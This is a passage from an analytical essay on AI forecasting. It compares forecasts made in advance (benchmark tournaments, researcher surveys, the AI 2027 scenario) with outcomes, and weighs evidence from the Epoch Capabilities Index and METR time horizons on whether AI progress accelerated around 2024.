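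He supports his case by claiming that AI companies earn about a ten-thousandth of the tens of trillions of dollars paid to the world's office workers. The gap was already closer to a thousandfold, because Altman had said in November 2025 that OpenAI would end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. It has narrowed since. His comparison with immigrants also fails where the law requires a human, because a hospital can employ a foreign radiologist who obtains a licence, which a program can't do.

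Driverless cars were delayed mainly because they weren't reliable enough. Arizona allowed them years before Waymo opened its service there, and companies had a strong incentive to remove their drivers. In radiology, weak programs and legal rules both held AI back, and employment figures can't separate their effects.

The developers in METR's first trial already had AI tools and were free to use them, so slow adoption cannot explain the result. The tools didn't help enough on those tasks. Among developers who took part in both trials, the estimated effect of using AI went from 19% slower to 18% faster within about a year. The uncertainty is large, but if the change is real, AI tools overcame this limitation much sooner than driverless cars overcame theirs.

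## How forecasts made in advance compared with results

Once people know how something turned out, they often misremember what they expected. A forecast written down beforehand doesn't have this problem. If researchers also fix the list of questions in advance, nobody can pick only the successes or only the failures.

A single wrong forecast still proves little. Someone who gives a probability of 2% to each of fifty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. But the event does count against the forecaster. Suppose you are 90% sure that a forecaster is reliable, so that events they rate at 2% happen 2% of the time. You allow a 10% chance that they badly underestimate AI, and that such events really happen 20% of the time. If one of them happens, the chance that they underestimate AI becomes

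(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 53%

If the event had not happened, the chance would have fallen only from 10% to about 8%. More surprises would strengthen the case only if they had separate causes. When one new method raises scores on four tests at once, getting all four forecasts wrong is closer to one mistake than to four.

### Test scores rose faster than forecasters expected

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the website Hypermind predicted the scores for 30 June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

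| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Label small images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

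Results on MATH and MMLU were far outside the range the forecasters considered likely. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they made their predictions, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted. He had thought the MATH forecasts were too optimistic.

Hypermind limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which made some of them look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

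The size of the first-year error also depended on a coincidence. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published the result on 30 June, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasts would have been slightly too high. When scores rise in jumps, the same forecast can look too low or too high depending on the deadline.

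Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the one benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. It measures robustness, or how well a program performs when someone is trying to make it fail. Superhuman Go programs are also vulnerable to such attempts, so forecasters who expect AI to improve evenly may overestimate progress in robustness.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023, by which time the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had expected slightly more on MATH and slightly less on MMLU, but both results were well within his range. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people and gives more weight to those with better records, did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again greatly underestimated MMLU. Some forecasters had therefore adjusted within a year, after seeing Minerva's result.

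The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a four-stage process. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others improve theirs.

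According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups thought the scores that AI later achieved were unlikely.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these results were unrelated, multiplying the probability ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 17 to 1. But all three benchmarks depend on the same improvements in language models, so the evidence is much weaker. Part of the gap between experts and superforecasters may also come from what they had read. Superforecasters had apparently not taken Minerva's 50.3% into account in the first stage, when they gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. They later raised their forecasts.

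### Who expected an olympiad gold?

The probabilities below are for an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2021 | 8% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% |
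| Manifold, a betting site that uses play money | Early 2022 | 40% to 58% |

The Manifold figures are the least reliable, because the market was new and one person's bet moved it from 58% to 40%. Still, they show that the gold medals surprised some people more than others. Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate than Christiano's, but even he thought gold was less likely than not.

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms of their disagreement and how he would respond to each result. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, which means that an observer should double the weight of his view relative to Christiano's:

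log₂(16% / 8%) = 1

If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only log₂(92% / 84%), or about an eighth of a bit, because a rare event provides much less information when it doesn't happen than when it does.

Christiano also wrote that a win could raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%. He planned smaller changes if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as happened in 2025.

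Paul Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. To avoid later arguments, he fixed a rule for choosing that problem. It would be Problem 6, unless Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it would be Problem 3. The rule selects Problem 3 for 2024, which AlphaProof failed to solve, and Problem 6 for 2025, which neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's model solved. AI won gold sooner than Christiano expected, but his forecast about the hardest problem was right.

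Christiano said there was almost no trend to extrapolate from, because few people had worked on programs that prove theorems. He also said that he and Yudkowsky had not studied the question carefully, so observers might reasonably change their views less than the formula suggests.

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a forecast made with enough confidence to risk money on it. But the bet came after the release of GPT-4, when it took less foresight than the forecasts of 2021 and 2022.

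After the gold medals, one commentator claimed that people could have predicted them from the trend in AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 20 minutes for software tasks at an 80% success rate. The commentator assumed that the horizon doubled every three months and allowed nine months of progress, including six for the delay between a company building a model and releasing it. Three doublings give 160 minutes, well above the average of 90 minutes that students have per olympiad problem.

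The commentator said he had predicted the result in advance, but his published calculation is hindsight because it dates from after the contest. It also depends on his assumptions. For example, if the time horizon doubled every six months, it would reach only about 57 minutes. Another person started from Google's Deep Think, which had scored about 50% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in May, and used similar reasoning to conclude that gold would take until about November.

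The commentator then applied his method to a future result, forecasting a score of more than 80% by the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a test of using a computer. The best score was 72.6%, so the forecast was respectable but slightly too optimistic. It gives no reason to think the method would have predicted the olympiad result.

### Were forecasters too cautious about everything?

The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, which suggests that people don't underestimate AI simply because they are cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

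Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no good evidence that it beat extending the trend.

The rules' success doesn't show that extending trends would have predicted the AI results. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or numbers that change slowly. There was also hardly any trend to extend for the olympiad.

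The tournament's results are also little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe, because participants with more accurate short-term forecasts did not consistently hold any particular view of long-term risks. The groups still disagree about AGI. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that it exists, while experts gave 9%.

In 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with 111 questions about AI, which covered more than test scores. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and checked where each result fell within the range of values that Metaculus had predicted. If forecasts have no bias, about half the results should fall above the middle of the range.

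Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no sign of bias. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, though that difference could be due to chance.

The pattern suggests that AI's test performance improved faster than its wider effects grew, but Prieto warns that some of the other measures have little to do with AI. The questions about computing power included the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the answers also date from before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when fewer people used AI.

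Forecasters in this tournament were not very accurate in either direction. About 70% of their forecasts were better than spreading the probability evenly over all the possible values, and their average score was well below Metaculus's usual score on questions with a numerical answer. When they were too optimistic, it was often by a wide margin. An earlier analysis, from July 2021, had found weak evidence across 64 AI questions that forecasters expected too much progress. Forecasters have not always underestimated AI, and their clearest underestimates concern test scores after 2021.

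### The tasks researchers named in 2016

Surveys of AI researchers cover many tasks that would not usually appear on a list of milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, asking when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The researchers expected AI to be able to do 20 of the tasks within ten years.

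Levermore (2023) judged that AI could do ten of the tasks by February 2023, while the researchers' forecasts implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

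Levermore then tested changes to the forecasts, and each made the score worse. It would have been about 0.27 if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, so their timing was about right on average. When he shuffled the dates at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31, so the researchers also had some idea which tasks would come first.

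Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the same list later in 2023 and found six tasks that AI had done early and six that were late. Seven or eight were late according to the dates he gives, but some of those missed by a year or less.

| Task | Year researchers expected in 2016 | Alexander's assessment in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | Done in 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | Done in 2022 |
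| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Done in 2019 |
| Write a good history essay for high school | 2023 | Done in 2023 |
| Beat the best human players of the game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not done |
| Beat the best human players of the game StarCraft II | 2020 | Not done |
| Fold laundry | 2021 or 2022 | Not done |

Levermore also noticed that progress was faster than expected in writing and programming but slower in games and robotics. The average forecast was accurate largely because these opposite errors cancelled out. The slower-than-expected progress in robotics agrees with Margondai and colleagues' finding that people keep an advantage in physical work.

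Judging when AI has done a task is partly a matter of opinion. Alexander counted the history essay as done, for example, but Levermore had not. The survey asked when each task would be feasible for a well-funded laboratory within a year if it tried, and nobody can know this for tasks that no laboratory has attempted. AI may be late on some of the games because companies had little reason to work on them.

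Researchers had much less success when AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked almost the same questions again. Alexander found that nine tasks came earlier than they expected and none came later. The change may be smaller than this suggests, because he graded the survey only about a year afterwards. None of the researchers' median dates was earlier than 2024, so no task could yet have been late.

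The size of some of the errors is better evidence. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and, according to the judges, could do five of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Three more of the nine tasks had been possible before the survey began. AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. They may have assumed that the question meant something harder, although Alexander points out that their forecasts for ChatGPT's five tasks were just as poor.

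He suggests that people with no clear view tend to give a reasonable-sounding number of years whenever someone asks. If they always answered "six years", their predicted date would move six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas a fixed date would not move. The median date moved three years, about halfway between the two. The good results from 2016 may therefore be partly luck, because a standard answer for a moderately hard task happened to give about the right year.

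In 2016, the researchers were too pessimistic about mathematics. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for North American university students, in about 2050. By 2022, they expected this in 2027. Huang and Yang's program placed third at a different university contest in 2025, which suggests that the 2022 forecast was much closer. Researchers had corrected their view of mathematics before the olympiad gold medals, even while they were underestimating language models.

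### When researchers expect human-level AI

The surveys also asked some respondents when AI would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

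The 2019 result comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey that used a slightly easier definition of human-level AI and changed many of the questions. The other three results are more comparable with each other. AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years closer in one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the last two surveys. Researchers also brought forward their forecasts for many individual tasks. These changes are good evidence that progress that year surprised them, and it doesn't rely on their memory of what they had expected.

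The dates that survey respondents gave are poor guides to when human-level AI will arrive, and a change in the answers to the same question is more informative than any one answer. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every occupation, but in 2023 respondents' forecasts for these two abilities were 69 years apart. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected AI that could do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Differences this large suggest that most respondents had not thought the question through.

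### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In a survey around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
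| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters expected large gains on all five benchmarks and were close on most of them. Half of the forecasters also expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, so the group was far more optimistic about AI than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Their accuracy shows that some people foresaw the progress of 2025, but it doesn't show that most specialists did.

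The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 and its much higher score while the survey was under way. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low and those made afterwards were about ten points too high, so the combined median fell close to the result.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high because of faults in the benchmark. Epoch AI's reviewer doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, based on estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and estimated that at least 16% were. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so the median forecast of 88% may have been out of reach for a model that had not memorised answers.

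Revenue surprised forecasters most, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Judging by the few dozen written explanations, many forecasters also seemed to expect revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given about $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks. Revenue suggests at least that customers valued the products, so this error is evidence that forecasters underestimate AI on more than artificial tests.

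AI progress in 2025 was slower than the AI Futures Project had predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

"AI 2027" predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose to 74.5%, an increase of about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion several months later than the leading company in the scenario did, though its revenue was slightly higher than predicted. The scenario's authors judged that most of the events they described had happened on schedule, such as the arrival of AI agents that were impressive but unreliable.

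The authors reached the 65% figure by averaging their predictions by category, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%. Progress on time horizons matched the forecast they had intended to publish, but was only two-thirds as fast as the one on their published graph, which contained an error. The authors graded themselves and had an interest in the scenario looking accurate, but they published their calculations and chose the lower of the two averages.

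If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the rapid changes that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. An error of one or two years would be small compared with the differences between researchers' estimates, which span decades, but the largest changes in the scenario are still predictions.

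More recent forecasts may again have been too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had already built the model, so the sudden rise reflects when METR published its measurement. Even so, the forecasts were now less than half an hour above the longest measured horizon, with almost eight months of the year left.

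## Whether the overall rate of progress has increased

Forecasts of AI progress can turn out too low either because progress sped up or because the forecasters were too cautious from the start. Researchers need to measure the rate of progress directly to tell which.

The five milestones don't provide a common measure of progress. Researchers scored AlexNet by its error rate, AlphaGo by its Elo rating, OpenAI Five by the matches it won and the olympiad models by points out of 42. Nobody can say whether cutting the ImageNet error from 25.8% to 16.4% was a bigger step than gaining 800 Elo points at Go. A system that took both tests would have linked the two scales, but neither AlexNet nor AlphaGo can do the other's task. Plotting the five dates would show only how often impressive results appeared, which depends partly on what people chose to work on.

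Language models made a common scale possible because one model can attempt hundreds of tests. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index, while METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks can compare only a few generations of models. The earliest GPT models would all score zero on FrontierMath, while o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how to join such tests together. They estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, using the formula

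score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then lets a model solve many of them at once.

The invented example below has three models and two benchmarks. Both slopes are 1, and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

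| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

A's score of 50% puts its ability at 0. B's 88% puts its ability at 2, because σ(2) is about 0.88. B scored only 27% on the hard benchmark, and σ(−1) is about 0.27, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3, which is 1 above B's ability. C's 73% on the hard benchmark puts its ability 1 above that difficulty, at 4. A and C never took the same test, but B's scores on both tests put them on the same scale. The formula also predicts that A would score about 5% on the hard benchmark and C about 98% on the easy one.

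In practice the slopes are unknown too, and no set of numbers fits every score perfectly, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores overall. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

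A single number doesn't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Krakauer found that scores became less uniform across benchmarks after reasoning models appeared, so a single number may also describe recent models less well than older ones.

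### The break in 2024

Epoch AI looked at the highest index score achieved at each date from December 2021 to December 2025, during which 17 models set the record. It fitted one straight line to the records, then two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The fit was best with a break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 afterwards, a speedup that Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

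Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a closer fit alone does not show that the trend changed. Epoch AI therefore used two standard measures, AIC and BIC, that penalise a formula for each extra parameter. Lower values are better. AIC fell from 48.8 for one line to 43.6 for two, which favours the break by e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5 to 1. BIC, which has a larger penalty here, favours it by 5.7 to 1. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records, and two lines scored better in about 90% of them on AIC and 80% on BIC.

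This is fairly good evidence that the rate increased, but it doesn't establish by how much or when. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate for the size of the increase, and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The comparison also left out curves that bend gradually, which might fit as well as a sudden break. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, and dated it to October 2024.

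Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed the question of gradual change by comparing eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to early results from the index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. They then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. All but WeirdML showed clear acceleration. Two separate lines described those three best, with reasoning models starting higher than other models and improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well.

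Since then the index has risen at a steady rate. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Its trend line put the record at about 165 in early September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra, released two days after Epoch AI collected the data, scored 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model. That is 17 points above GPT-5, which came out thirteen months earlier, or a rise of about 16 points a year.

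The index therefore shows no sign of a second acceleration in 2026, although some people suspected one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cautioned that a striking result on tasks that models do step by step with tools was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. He thought AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

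By November, METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, according to the website Globaia. The benchmark trend behind this estimate came from Anthropic's own version of the index and included unreleased models. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. If the estimate is right, scores of released models may not show the change until later.

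### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which starts with timing people on 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a physics simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

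The people were skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in 30 minutes and another in 120, the length is √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable times.

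Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR describes this with a curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a horizon of one hour would then have these chances:

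| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

METR starts with a model's successes and failures, fits a curve to them, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, this is not how long the model can work unattended. A model might take two minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

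Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this rate more than the horizon of any one model, because if the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's estimated horizon will be too long, but the rate of growth may still be about right.

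More recent estimates are faster. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, used a revised set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of d days multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/d) each year:

- 207 days gives 2^1.76, or about 3.4 times a year.
- 89 days gives 2^4.10, or about 17 times a year.

A one-hour horizon would grow to about 12 hours in two years if it doubled every 207 days, and to almost 300 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The 89-day estimate was probably too short, because in March 2026 METR corrected its method and cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, which is an eightfold increase per year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's horizon at 80% success, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic,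 June 2026) gives roughly four. Both are still much shorter than the 207 days METR found for 2019 to 2025.

### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Too few of the tasks are long enough for the best models to fail at them.

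Suppose the hardest part of a test is ten eight-hour tasks. By the simplified formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve 67% of them, and one with a 32-hour horizon should solve 80%. The expected difference is about one task, so luck on a single task could double or halve the estimated horizon. Uncertainty was already large for shorter horizons. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, as listed by Epoch AI, is 4.8 hours, with a range from less than 2 hours to more than 20.

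Analysts who fit trends to these figures therefore leave out the longest horizons, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does. Horizons at 80% success remain easier to measure, because even Mythos's horizon of about three hours is well within the range of METR's tasks.

### Does the acceleration depend on the scale?

The same results can show progress speeding up, slowing down or staying steady, depending on the units, as in the invented benchmark below. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of questions a model gets right.

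| Year | Correct | Gain in percentage points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | | −3 | |
| 2 | 12% | 7 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 27% | 15 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 88% | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 95% | 7 | 3 | 1 |

In Epoch AI's formula, a one-unit gain in ability adds the same amount to a model's log-odds on a given benchmark, whatever its starting score. If ability rises steadily, the log-odds also rise steadily, while progress in percentage points speeds up at first and slows down near 100%. Using log-odds avoids this artificial slowdown, but it doesn't make every ten-point gain on the index equally useful or equally hard to achieve.

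The units also explain why people describe the index as rising steadily and time horizons as growing exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on their original scale predicts its horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85) through the formula

horizon = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

The ability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. Linear growth in ability therefore produces exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours.

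Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked for a similar problem within METR's scale. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated difficulty from the results of 26 models on METR's current set of 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also report that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates, because METR had no valid times from human testers for those tasks.

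Leading models crossed most of this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes in March 2023, and o1's was 39 minutes in December 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore come from the scale. But horizons kept growing fast beyond the easy stretch, rising more than sevenfold from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or doubling about every 119 days. That rate is based on only two models, and one of their horizons is very uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

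### Software tasks and success half the time

A program can check all of METR's tasks, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Epoch AI similarly warns that the three of its measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. WeirdML, which did not accelerate, gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have probably not focused on in training. However, its data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so they might not show an acceleration even if there was one.

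Kwa and colleagues tested whether their trend holds for more realistic work. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. Margondai and colleagues cite a later METR study that found broadly similar doubling times in nine areas. They also cite a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, so the trend doesn't extend to all work. The evidence for acceleration is good in programming and mathematics but limited elsewhere.

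A model's measured time horizon also depends on whose working times are used. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code. A model with a one-hour horizon by the contractors' times might have a horizon of only 3 to 12 minutes by the maintainers'. If that ratio stays the same, the doubling time does not change, but models reach a given level of usefulness later. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 18 means a delay of about 17 months.

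Success half the time is also a low standard for most work. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task essentially useless, because a project may need several such tasks in a row, and all of them have to succeed, as in Todd's twenty-step example.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The stricter standard therefore delays when models reach a given horizon without slowing the trend. A fivefold gap amounts to a delay of about 16 months at the older rate, or nine months if horizons double every four months. It is uncertain whether this holds for the much higher reliability that many jobs require, because METR has too few tasks to measure success rates of 95% or more. Kirgis and colleagues found that newer models were much more accurate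 on a test of web research and reasoning, but only slightly more likely to get the same result when they repeated a task.

### The slow year after GPT-4

The apparent size of the acceleration depends on where the data start. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 109.0 in mid-December 2021 to 125.8 when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. Over the next thirteen months it rose by only 1.5 points. The average of about 8 points a year before April 2024 therefore combines a fast period with an almost flat one. METR's figures show a similar pause, with a horizon of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024.

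An analysis that begins with GPT-4 compares recent progress mainly with that slow period, which helps explain why Epoch AI's later study gives an earlier rate of 6 points a year instead of 8. If the scores from 2021 and 2022 are roughly right, the rate of 15.5 points a year after April 2024 was only slightly higher than the rate before GPT-4. But Epoch AI warns that those early scores are very uncertain. Google's GLaM, which holds the December 2021 record, has an estimated score between 89 and 116. If its true score was near 89, progress before GPT-4 would have been faster than progress after April 2024.

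The fast period since 2024 is still unusual for its length. It had lasted more than two years by September 2026, while the one before GPT-4 lasted little more than a year in these data.

### Do benchmarks saturate faster?

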